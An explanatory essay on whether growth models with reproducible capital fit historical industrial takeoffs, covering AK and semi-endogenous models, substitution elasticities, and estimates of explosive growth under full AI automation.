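# Do growth models with reproducible capital predict the timing and scale of historical industrial takeoffs?

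## What do these models predict, and how can history test them?

A growth model is a set of equations that links an economy's output to the inputs it uses, such as workers, machines, buildings, land and technical knowledge. Economists use these models to explain why output rises and why it rises faster in some periods and countries than in others. Machines and buildings are capital, which is made from output, so an economy that produces more can build more capital and raise its output again. Workers can't be produced this way, and in the standard models that difference keeps growth steady. If machines could do all the work that people do, the same equations would make output grow many times faster than it ever has. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made economists interested in this result, but it concerns capital and labour in general, and economic history provides evidence on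 parts of it.

### Output and its inputs

Output here means gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Gross world product is the sum of GDP over all countries. Because growth compounds, modest differences in the annual growth rate lead to large differences in output over time.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 25 years, starting from 1 |
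|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 years | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 10.8 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 |

Output per person in the United States has grown 2% a year for the last 150 years (Halperin, *Macrohistory in Six Facts*). World output grows somewhat faster, because population is rising and poorer countries are catching up. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* projected world growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. The fastest national growth spurts have run at roughly 10% a year. The usual threshold for an output explosion is world growth of 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Davidson (2021) uses this threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tighten it by requiring gross world product to exceed 130% of its highest level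 in any earlier year, which excludes a world that crashes and then merely recovers.

The core of a growth model is the production function, a rule that gives output for any combination of inputs. A common form is

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ capital, $L$ labour and $A$ the level of technology. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how strongly output responds to capital, and one third is a typical value. Suppose an economy doubles its machines and keeps the same workers. Output rises by 26%. If it doubles them again, output reaches 59% above the starting point, although the second doubling took twice as many new machines as the first. These are diminishing returns: each extra machine adds less, since at some point the workers have their hands full with the machines they already run.

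Doubling the workers along with the machines doubles output, because one could copy every factory and its staff. Economists call this constant returns to scale. The copied factories need no new ideas, because any number of them can use the same design at once. If technology also improves, output more than doubles, so returns to all the inputs together, including technology, are increasing.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined inputs. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. If output grows 3% a year, capital 3% and labour 1%, and $\alpha$ is one third, capital contributes 1 percentage point of the growth and labour about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth, which includes better technology, better organisation and any errors in measuring output, capital or labour.

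Diminishing returns limit how much investment alone can grow an economy. If people invest a fifth of output each year and a twentieth of the capital stock wears out, capital stops growing once it is worth four years of output, because investment then only replaces what wears out. After that, the economy needs more workers or better technology to grow.

The analysis below depends on the distinction between reproducible and fixed inputs. The stock of a reproducible input, such as machines, rises when people invest more output in it. (Davidson calls these inputs "accumulable".) A fixed input can still grow, as the workforce of a rich country may, but it does not grow because the country produced more. An input can also change class. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes how this has happened. Before industrialisation, more food meant more surviving children, so labour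 was reproducible and land was the limit. In the industrial age, capital accumulated and technology advanced, and labour became the scarce input, which is why wages rose so far. Davidson dates the end of reproducible labour in the developed countries to about 1880, when birth rates began to fall even as incomes rose.

### A conditional prediction

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, which determines how much a fixed input holds back the economy. Plentiful machines can make up for scarce workers if the elasticity is above one, but if it is below one, the scarce input limits output no matter how much of the other there is. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. In their survey of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) likewise put today's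 value at no more than one. They show that lasting growth then requires technology that makes each worker more productive. In the developed world, such technology has advanced at about 2% a year.

The prediction of an explosion comes from mostly the same model under a different condition, full automation. Capital, including AI and robots, can then do every task in production at no more than the cost of human labour, so labour no longer limits output and capital can multiply by producing more capital. If technology stays fixed, growth settles at a constant rate that depends on how many machines a machine can make in a year and what share of output people invest. If technology advances, the growth rate rises over time. Full automation does not mean 30% growth by definition, because growth can stay below that threshold if machines copy themselves slowly or people save almost nothing.

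The cost clause in the definition matters because a robot that can do a job, but costs ten times the wage, changes nothing yet. Trammell and Korinek add that high costs may only delay the change. If machines that can do all work are possible at some price, and wages keep rising, firms will eventually find it profitable to build them.

No economy has ever met this condition. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators of an automation-driven transformation, and in July 2026 its researchers saw no decisive evidence of one. Output growth was near its historical average, and TFP growth showed no break. They counted capital's rising share of income as strong evidence, but that share had long been rising, and a slow rise is compatible with ordinary growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive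 growth this century, but they warn that this forecast extends economic models beyond the range in which anyone has tested them.

### Four indirect tests

The full case has never occurred, so history can only test parts of it. Four historical periods each contain some part of it.

During the millennia in which population rose with output, nearly every input except land was reproducible. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and ideas raised output again. Models with this loop predict accelerating growth. Full automation would create a loop of the same form with machines in place of people, but it would run faster, because a factory can build a machine in days while a child takes nearly two decades to become a worker. Land also stayed fixed. The period can therefore show whether growth accelerates when labour is reproducible, but it provides little evidence on whether growth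 can reach 30%. The evidence is also thin because estimates of ancient output are highly uncertain. Davidson notes that it is hard to rule out either a smooth acceleration or a single slow step around the Industrial Revolution.

The British takeoff, the lasting shift to faster growth in the decades around 1800, also resembles full automation in that a fixed input stopped limiting the economy. The forum post *Explosive growth from substitution* draws this parallel from work by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. Population, wages and the capital stock all rose quickly in Britain after 1750. If land had mattered as much as before, it would have become scarcer relative to everything else and rents would have soared, but they stayed almost flat. This is good evidence that production came to depend less on land. The post credits steam power and coal, though the support for that explanation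 is mainly the timing. The main difference from full automation is that Britain still needed workers, who became the next limit on growth. Annual growth also stayed in the low single digits, so it was not explosive in the sense used here.

Countries that industrialised in the twentieth century come closest to the full-automation case in how fast they invested. Around 1900 Japan and South Korea were, on Halperin's comparison, about as poor as sub-Saharan Africa is today, and both later came close to US income levels. If capital alone could drive growth, these economies should have kept growing fast for as long as investment stayed very high, whereas under diminishing returns their growth should have faded as capital per worker rose. The test is imperfect because people still had to run the machines and these countries could copy existing technology, which an economy at the frontier cannot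 do. Another reason for caution is that Kydland and Prescott (1994), who built their own work on the standard growth model, concede in *The Computational Experiment* that it "fails spectacularly" on questions of economic development.

The last piece of evidence is a long period of automation in which growth stayed steady. Machines have been taking over human tasks since the Industrial Revolution; Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, trace the line from hoes to horse-drawn ploughs, tractors and satellite guidance. In a later draft, they estimate that, task by task, the productivity of capital in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Yet growth per person held at about 2% a year. This steadiness is most striking in the American figures, and Davidson finds less of it in England and Western Europe. The missing condition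 is complete automation. Some tasks always remained for people, and where output needs every task, the least productive ones limit total output. Economists call such tasks weak links, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

The long period of steady growth is therefore strong evidence against any model in which each further bit of automation speeds up growth. It is much weaker evidence against a model in which growth stays steady while a tenth of the tasks still need people and explodes when none do, because nobody has observed an economy in which no task needs people.

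### Direction, date and size

A model can be right about one aspect of a takeoff and wrong about another. The easiest to get right is direction, meaning whether growth rises, falls or holds steady when the stated condition changes. The date is harder, since a model may rightly imply that a growing population speeds up growth and still put the takeoff several centuries too early. A model could also get the date right and the size wrong, for example by forecasting 30% growth when growth levels off at 5%.

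Predictions of direction, timing and size also rest on different parts of the model. Direction mostly follows from the model's structure, especially which inputs are reproducible and whether returns to them diminish. Dates and sizes depend on numbers such as saving rates, the cost of a machine that replaces a worker, and the speed at which ideas get harder to find. A model that correctly predicts the direction of a historical change therefore lends little support to a particular figure for the growth rate under full automation. For example, the British case could confirm that escaping a fixed input raises growth without providing any evidence of how fast machines can copy themselves.

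### Fitted facts and predicted facts

Economists choose many of those numbers by calibration, setting a model's parameters so that it reproduces selected facts before using it to predict others. Kydland and Prescott compare this to marking a thermometer. The maker dips it into icy water and marks 0, then into boiling water and marks 100. A correct reading in lukewarm water would then be some evidence that the thermometer works, but a reading of 0 in icy water would not, because the maker set that mark.

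A growth model can match history because it was built from that history. In the models that most long-range forecasts use, the modeller sets the rate of technological progress as an input, usually a constant. If that constant comes from the record of rich countries, the model will show steady growth of 2% per person, and the match is no evidence for how the model treats capital and labour. Known facts can also shape a model's structure. Kydland and Prescott recount that a list of known growth facts influenced how economists built the standard theory.

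The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a dispute over whether facts used to build a model can also support it. Ronald Giere argued that they cannot, because they had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson answered with an urn of black and white tickets. Someone who draws many tickets and sets the estimated share of black ones to match the draws has fitted a hypothesis to the data, yet the data still support it very well. John Worrall reconciles the two points by arguing that a fact used to fix a free parameter supports that value of the parameter, provided there are separate grounds for trusting the underlying theory, but does not supply those grounds. Howson's example meets this condition because nobody doubts how drawing from an urn works, whereas it is in question whether an economy works like a given production function. Economists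 can therefore use data on income shares to determine $\alpha$ if production has the assumed form, but not to show that it has that form.

On this view, a model written in the 1990s predicts a fact about the year 1500 if its author did not need the fact to build it. This makes historical tests possible, but also easy to contaminate. Every growth economist knows that Britain industrialised around 1800, and may favour assumptions that lead to that date without ever entering it in a model. Extra parameters add to the risk, because a flexible enough model will fit the noise in old data as closely as the real pattern.

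Models of very long-run growth have a mixed record. In earlier versions, more output supports more people, who produce more ideas, which raise output again. Growth should therefore have kept accelerating after 1900, but it did not. Later versions add a mechanism that lowers birth rates once an economy matures, and growth then levels off as observed. This addition is reasonable because the fall in birth rates is well documented independently of the theory. Yet Erdil and Besiroglu list the absence of faster growth in the twentieth century among the predictions of semi-endogenous growth theory, in which research drives growth but ideas get harder to find. Economists assume that ideas get harder to find largely to explain why a fast-growing research effort produced only steady growth, so the steady growth cannot also count as a successful prediction.

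## Why does output explode when capital can replace labour?

In the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, people invest a share $s$ of output and a share $\delta$ of the capital wears out each year, so capital grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot K}{K} = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

where $\dot K$ is the yearly change in capital. With $s$ and $\delta$ constant, growth depends on $Y/K$, the output that a unit of capital yields in a year. If this yield falls as capital piles up, growth fades. Letting capital do the work of labour stops the fall, and research can turn it into a rise.

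### Growth from capital alone dies out

Suppose the production function is again $Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ at one third, a constant workforce and no technical progress. People save 25% of output, 5% of the capital wears out each year, and the capital stock starts out worth three years of output, a capital-output ratio of 3. Capital initially grows 3.3% a year (25% divided by 3, minus 5%), and output grows a third as fast, at 1.1%. After 21 years the ratio has risen to 4, and capital grows only 1.25% a year. Growth approaches zero as the ratio nears 5, and output levels off 29% above where it started. A higher saving rate would raise this ceiling but not remove it.

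Capital also amplifies technical progress. If TFP grows at a rate $g$, output per worker eventually grows at $g/(1-\alpha)$, because better technology yields extra output and people invest part of it in capital. TFP growth of 1.3% a year therefore supports growth of about 2% in output per worker when $\alpha$ is one third. It would support 26% if $\alpha$ were 0.95. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula breaks down, since capital can then sustain growth without technical progress.

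### Capital that does all the work

Full automation corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. Extra machines no longer need people to run them, so their returns do not diminish, and output is proportional to capital:

$$Y = AK, \qquad \frac{\dot Y}{Y} = sA - \delta$$

Economists call this the AK model, where $A$ is the yearly output per unit of capital, the inverse of the capital-output ratio. With the saving and depreciation rates above, a ratio of 3 gives growth of 3.3% a year and a ratio of 0.7 gives about 31%. Both growth rates stay constant as long as $A$ does.

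An AK economy needs a capital-output ratio below about 0.71 to reach 30% growth, which means that machines produce goods worth their own price in less than nine months. The ratio in the United States today is about 3.5 on the figures that Erdil and Besiroglu use. That is a poor guide to the ratio under full automation, because workers contribute to today's output, and the robots and computers that replaced them would add to the capital stock.

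John von Neumann had described an economy of this kind in a lecture in 1932. Its industries turn goods into other goods, workers are available in any number at a subsistence wage, and owners reinvest everything beyond subsistence, so the whole economy expands at a constant rate. In 1991 Sergio Rebelo showed that growth can last even if most industries use land or labour, provided that some core set of capital goods can be made using only capital goods. Trammell and Korinek give an example in which machines build machines but consumer goods still take workers, with an elasticity of substitution between machines and workers of exactly one. If the machine stock grows 30% a year and $\alpha$ is one third, consumption grows 10% a year and labour keeps its share of income. If the elasticity were below one, the number of workers would limit consumption.

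Growth accelerates once $A$ rises. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, add technical progress at a rate $g$ to the AK model, which makes the growth rate $g + sA - \delta$. If $A$ starts at one third and improves by 1.3% a year, output growth starts at 4.6% and takes about 107 years to reach 30%. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about how people trade present for future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough as people grow richer to prevent the acceleration.

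### When output also pays for research

In the AK model, technology either stands still or improves for free. Paul Romer's 1986 model linked it to investment. When firms invest, they also create knowledge that other firms can use, so the returns to investment are higher for the economy than for any one firm, and growth can speed up over time. Semi-endogenous models, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, give research its own equation:

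$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,A^{-\phi}R^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is TFP, $R$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how strongly progress responds to more research, and is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. When people do the research and their number grows at rate $n$, TFP growth settles at $(\lambda/\phi)\,n$. Growth cannot stay above this rate for long, because each advance makes the next one harder. Slow population growth therefore limits research as well as production.

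Under full automation, machines also do the research, and they are funded from output. Erdil and Besiroglu combine the research equation with the production function $Y = AK^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures returns to capital after automation. It equals one if doubling the machines doubles output, and is lower if a fixed input such as land limits production.

Two substitutions show whether growth accelerates in this economy. Capital comes from saved output, so over time it grows roughly in line with output. Putting $K \propto Y$ into the production function gives $Y \propto A^{1/(1-\beta)}$. With $\beta$ at 0.75, for instance, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 4%. Research spending is a constant share of output, so it rises by the same 4%. Putting $R \propto A^{1/(1-\beta)}$ into the research equation then gives

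$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto A^{\frac{\lambda}{1-\beta}-\phi}$$

If the exponent is positive, each advance in technology speeds up the next one. This requires $\lambda/(1-\beta) > \phi$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi} + \beta > 1$$

Growth is hyperbolic if the sum is above one and exponential if it is exactly one. If the sum is below one, the growth rate falls towards zero. Treating capital as proportional to output simplifies the derivation, but Erdil and Besiroglu prove the same condition without that assumption.

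They take $\lambda/\phi$ from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who estimate it at 0.32 for TFP in the whole US economy. At that value, research effort has to double for every 25% rise in TFP to keep TFP growth steady. Bloom and co-authors find that the United States has had to double its research effort every 13 years to do this. Ideas are quickly getting harder to find, yet the condition still holds for any $\beta$ above 0.68.

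The result depends more on automating production than on automating research. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do the research but production still needs workers, so output is limited to $A$ times the workforce. Growth then accelerates only if $\lambda/\phi$ exceeds one, and Bloom and co-authors estimate it at about one third. At that ratio, automating research raises long-run TFP growth only from a third of population growth to half of it. Aghion and colleagues derive infinite output at a finite date from automated research alone, but they assume that ideas get harder to find much more slowly than the Bloom estimate implies ($\phi$ below 1 instead of about 3, if $\lambda$ is 1). They point out that this assumption may fail for machines too, because a better researcher does not change how many good ideas there are to find.

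The figure of 0.32 is an average across industries for human researchers. Trammell and Korinek cite work suggesting that research drew in less able people as it expanded. Correcting for this raises the ratio to about 0.6, and copies of one excellent AI researcher would not have the problem. In semiconductors the ratio may be as high as 5, if that industry gained nothing from research elsewhere. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another's tools. Its condition has the same form: growth explodes if the combined feedback from technology and higher output outweighs diminishing returns to ideas.

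In other theories of research, the feedback breaks down. In some, experiments have to be done in sequence, which limits the rate of progress however much is spent. In others, firms do research to earn profits until a rival overtakes them. Faster innovation shortens that period, so firms have less reason to invest in research even though the economy could afford it. Aghion and colleagues build an example in which automating one of two research steps lowers growth. The hyperbolic condition assumes that research keeps receiving its share of output, but in these models it might not.

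### How long until the equation reaches infinity?

Hyperbolic growth means that the growth rate rises with output. Suppose it rises with output to the power $\varepsilon$, starting from a growth rate $g$ and an output level $Y_0$:

$$\frac{\dot Y}{Y} = g\left(\frac{Y}{Y_0}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

Separating the variables and integrating gives

$$Y(t) = Y_0\,(1-\varepsilon g t)^{-1/\varepsilon}$$

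The bracket shrinks to zero at $t^* = 1/(\varepsilon g)$, when output becomes infinite. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II explosion. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, so that doubling output doubles the growth rate, output becomes infinite after 33 years if growth starts at 3%, and after a little over three years if it starts at 30%.

The research model implies a much weaker acceleration. A bound in Erdil and Besiroglu's proof gives

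$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda/\phi + \beta - 1}{1/\phi + \beta}$$

and solving the equations close to the final date gives the same value. With the Bloom estimate, and $\lambda$ set to 1, the times are as follows.

| Returns to capital, β | ε | Time to infinity from 3% growth | Time to infinity from 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 138 years | 14 years |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 185 years | 18 years |
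| 0.75 | 0.07 | 510 years | 51 years |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 1,700 years | 170 years |

Output will never be infinite, so $t^*$ is best read as the latest date at which the equation could still hold. An economy that starts at 3% growth takes nine tenths of the time to $t^*$ to reach 30%. In the first row, that is 124 years, during which output rises about 13,000-fold. The feedback through research is too slow to produce a quick explosion from 3% growth, so a quick explosion has to come mainly from the jump in growth when cheap machines replace workers.

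These times are also less certain than the condition, because the condition depends only on the ratio $\lambda/\phi$, while the speed also depends on $\phi$ separately. Trammell and Korinek note that the Bloom data cannot show whether $\lambda$ and $\phi$ are both high or both low. If $\lambda$ were 0.2 and the ratio still 0.32, the 138 years would become 271.

### When capital replaces only some of the labour

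So far capital has either needed workers in the usual way or not at all. Economists describe the cases in between with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution $\sigma$:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{3}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{2}{3}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weights mean that capital initially earns a third of income. Suppose capital, labour and output all start at 1, and capital then grows while labour stays fixed.

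| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the machines | Output with 10,000 times the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 1,156 |
| Perfect substitutes | 34 | 3,334 |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, labour limits output no matter how many machines are added. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, adding machines cannot raise output by more than half. When the elasticity is above one, output per machine falls only to a floor as machines accumulate, so production comes to resemble the AK model even though people still do some of the work.

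An elasticity above one does not guarantee lasting growth. In the row for an elasticity of 2, output per unit of capital eventually falls to a ninth of its initial level. If the capital-output ratio started at 3, a machine then produces about 4% of its value a year. People save a quarter of this, or less than 1% of the machine's value, while 5% of the capital wears out each year, so growth stops. For growth to last, machines must be able to replace workers and also produce enough that the savings from their output more than cover wear.

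In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, output requires many tasks, and people do each one until a machine takes it over. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, and $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that machines do. Growth is again $g/(1-\alpha)$, so raising automation from one third of tasks to two thirds would double growth from 2% to 4%. Aghion and colleagues object that the model conflicts with the American experience of the twentieth century, when growth was steady and capital's share of income was fairly stable.

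They therefore set the elasticity between tasks below one. If people still do a fraction $f$ of the tasks and capital is abundant in the rest, output cannot exceed

$$L\,f^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on output is 100 times what people could produce unaided when they do a tenth of the tasks, and 400 times when they do a twentieth. Automation raises the ceiling by concentrating the same workers on fewer tasks. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling rises at a constant rate. Growth can then stay at 2% while the automated share approaches 100%, and the ceiling disappears only when $f$, the share of tasks people do, reaches zero.

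Growth could still explode temporarily before output reached a ceiling that high. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the same hundredfold gain and point out that growth would be explosive if the gain arrived quickly enough. If it took 17 years, growth would average slightly more than 30% a year, but they concede that automation could take much longer.

The elasticity also determines whether hyperbolic growth needs full automation, which explains much of the disagreement about partial automation. Aghion and colleagues show that full automation isn't necessary when the elasticity is exactly one. In that case, if the Bloom estimate holds, machines need to do just over 68% of production tasks if they do all the research, and 84% if they do half of it. The forum post *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* likewise concludes that enough partial automation makes growth hyperbolic in a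 standard semi-endogenous model. If the elasticity is below one, both thresholds become 100%, because any tasks left to people limit output.

### Automation that feeds on output

In these models, the pace of automation is an assumption. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), it depends on output, because performing a task generates data that make machines better at it. Machine productivity is proportional to the stock of data raised to a power $\eta$ between zero and one, so returns to data diminish. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker.

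If the capital stock is fixed and tasks do not substitute for one another too easily, machines eventually do nearly all of them. The share left to people falls slowly, as a power of time.

The result changes when people can also invest in more capital. In a simplified version with identical tasks, output then becomes infinite and automation complete by a finite date, even if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. Once machines do everything, output is $AK$. Data accumulate with past output, and so does capital if people save a constant share of output and little capital wears out. $A$ is then proportional to $K^{\eta}$, and output to $K^{1+\eta}$. Output explodes even with diminishing returns to data, because the exponent on capital exceeds one for any positive $\eta$. Farboodi and colleagues note that a special case of their model resembles Romer's 1986 model, with data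 in place of general know-how.

The paper shows that weak links need not stop an explosion if machines keep improving at every task, but it gives less reason to expect that they will. In the model, enough data can make a machine arbitrarily productive at any task, so no task remains permanently with people. A single task that machines could never learn would restore the ceiling. The link between data and productivity is also an assumption, based on evidence that AI models make fewer errors as they train on more data. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that treating fewer errors as higher economic productivity is a substantial leap.

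### Does the result rest on a knife-edge?

AK models have long faced the objection that they produce steady growth only if returns to capital are exactly one. If returns are slightly lower, growth eventually dies out, and if they are slightly higher, output reaches infinity at a finite date. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) applies this objection to Erdil and Besiroglu and calls their explosion "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics".

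The objection is correct about the very long run, but it matters much less over a few decades. In the AK economy with a capital-output ratio of 0.7 and no research, lowering the returns to capital from 1 to 0.95 reduces initial output growth from 31% a year to 29%. Growth is still 21% after 20 years and 15% after 50. With returns of 0.7, growth starts at 21%, falls to 6% after 20 years and is below 3% after 50. So returns have to be close to one to give decades of very fast growth, but they do not have to be exactly one.

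Adding research further widens the range of $\beta$ that gives hyperbolic growth, to anything above 0.68 with the Bloom estimate. Steady exponential growth is now the knife-edge case, since it requires $\lambda/\phi$ and $\beta$ to add up to exactly one. But just above the threshold, growth takes a long time to explode. At $\beta = 0.7$, an economy growing at 3% would need 1,700 years to explode, as the table of times above shows. The 0.68 threshold therefore answers the objection that the result depends on one exact value, but it does not show that growth would explode within a century at values that low.

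The Foundation for American Innovation also doubts that 0.32 would hold. It expects the return on research to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. The equation already includes part of this effect, because $\phi$ makes each advance harder than the last. The rest is a fair concern about extrapolation, because the estimate comes from an economy whose research effort doubled every 13 years, and automation might double it every year. If the ratio fell to 0.1, $\beta$ would have to exceed 0.9. The essay also claims that production would outrun consumption, but this is a weaker objection to these models. In the examples here, people consume three quarters of output at every date, so consumption grows as fast as production.

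The value of $\beta$ after full automation depends on which inputs remain fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu report that joint returns to labour and capital today appear to be well above 0.68. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in income below 5%, which suggests a $\beta$ of about 0.95 once capital does the work of labour. If resources were hard to replace, their share would rise as machines multiplied and resources became relatively scarcer. At the Bloom estimate, growth would stop accelerating once the resource share passed about a third.

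## How large and how soon would the explosion be under full automation?

Growth under full automation depends on how much output a unit of capital yields when machines do all the work, which no one has observed in any economy. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate it from the market price of the computer hardware for an AI that does one worker's job. In the simpler of their two growth models, technology does not improve and doubling all inputs doubles output, so growth comes only from adding AI workers and ordinary capital.

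### The price of an AI worker

Output in this model is

$$Y = A\,L^{0.7}K^{0.3}$$

where $L$ now counts AI workers as well as people. People save a share $s$ of output. They spend a fraction $f$ of their savings on AI workers, at $c$ dollars each, and the rest on ordinary capital. Once $Y$, $L$ and $K$ all grow at the same rate $g$, the yearly additions are $gL = sfY/c$ and $gK = s(1-f)Y$. Substituting these into the production function gives

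$$g = s\,A\,f^{0.7}(1-f)^{0.3}\,c^{-0.7}$$

Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes into AI workers. The value of $A$ comes from US data: 165 million workers, $70 trillion of capital and output of about $20 trillion. Setting $g$ to 30% then gives a maximum price of about $s^{10/7}$ times $165,000, close to the condition that Erdil and Besiroglu report:

$$c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

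For $c$ they start from Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that a human brain performs the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second. They estimate that this much computation costs about $15,000 on the H100, the leading data-centre chip when they wrote in 2023. A saving rate of 20% is then enough for 30% growth. Western countries have saved that much, and some East Asian countries have saved twice as much.

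The result is sensitive to the price, because a tenfold rise in $c$ cuts growth to a fifth.

| Price of an AI worker | Growth if people save 20% | Saving needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 150% | 4% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
| $37,500 | 16% | 38% |
| $115,000 | 7% | 83% |
| $150,000 | 6% | 100% |

The last row is for a brain that performs $10^{16}$ operations a second, towards the high end of Carlsmith's estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at that price. The $115,000 row adds an industrial robot at $100,000, roughly the price they cite for a spot-welding unit. They leave robots out of their own figure, although mass production would probably make robots much cheaper.

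The $37,500 row addresses a problem with the $15,000 figure. The calculation behind that figure assumes a $30,000 chip that uses $30,000 of energy over three years and does the work of 1.6 brains, so one year of an AI worker's time costs roughly $12,500. But in the model, $c$ is the price of a worker who lasts, and three years of service cost $37,500. If chips also need replacing every three years, and other capital wears out at 5% a year, 30% growth requires a saving rate of nearly 60%.

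Cheaper hardware would lower the required saving rate. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving of hardware prices about every 2.5 years. If that trend has held since 2023, the $37,500 has fallen to about $16,000 and the required saving rate is about a third of output. The trend may not continue during a boom, since a rush to build AI workers would push up the price of chips. All the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers.

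A brain's computation is also only a proxy for what an AI worker needs. Software could do a job with far less, or it could need more, at least at first. Developers can train one excellent system and copy it, which they can't do with people. The result therefore depends on cost. In the model, ordinary saving is enough for explosive growth, even without new technology, if the hardware and robots for one worker's job cost a few thousand dollars, but not if they cost $100,000.

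### How fast can an industrial base copy itself?

Forecasts of this size predate today's AI. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, AI is at first so expensive that it does only the jobs where its advantage over people is greatest. As computers get cheaper, it takes over most jobs, and growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%. The 40% figure is close to the rate at which Hanson assumed computers would improve, so it is only as reliable as that assumption. In a 2021 report, Davidson estimated a probability of about 30% that growth would become explosive this century if AI became sufficiently advanced.

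Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the calculation. He starts with government tables that show what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, then adds how much equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out. From these he computes the fastest rate at which the whole economy could grow if it reinvested all its output, as in von Neumann's 1932 model. The third part of the series allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and for production methods from any period since 1947. Its central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

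These are maximum rates because they apply only if people consume nothing beyond what production requires. The AK formula gives a rough estimate of growth when people consume more. If full reinvestment doubles output every year and 5% of capital wears out annually, saving a quarter of output gives growth of about 14%, and 30% growth requires saving more than 40%. If full reinvestment doubles output every four to eight months instead, saving a quarter gives growth of 24% to 59%. Binder's estimates therefore fall on both sides of the 30% threshold, depending on how much people save and whether the faster methods work.

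In their rough research note *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also estimate that robot factories using current physical technology would double about once a year. They expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years, and a final stage in which very small machines build things at speeds closer to physical limits. Both their estimate and Binder's assume that AI has already made human labour unnecessary, so the agreement between them offers limited reassurance.

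Today's industry is also poorly suited to rapid copying. The US economy produces many consumer goods and services but comparatively little machinery and metal, so it would have to restructure before it could grow at close to the maximum rate. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip production might be the main constraint, since doubling it every year with current technology could be difficult, but did not expect this to prevent a fairly fast expansion. Another objection, which accompanied a forum announcement of an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026), is that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. This seems right, because input-output tables can show how much steel it takes to build a steel mill but not when machines will be able to staff it.

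### Gains when people keep some of the tasks

The gain from partial automation is at most $f^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$, where $f$ is the fraction of tasks left to people and $\sigma$ is here the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This limit depends heavily on $\sigma$ as well as on $f$.

| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 4 times | 210 times |
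| 25% | 5.7 times | 8 times | 16 times | 43,000 times |
| 10% | 18 times | 32 times | 100 times | 49 million times |

The last column is unrealistic because no economy could build that many machines. The numbers at an elasticity of 0.5 also depend on a huge supply of machines. With a tenth of the tasks left to people, output rises tenfold if machines do ten times as much work on the automated tasks as people did before, 53-fold if they do a hundred times as much, and 92-fold if they do a thousand times as much. The hundredfold gain that Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise is the limit that output approaches as the machine workforce grows past a thousand times the human one.

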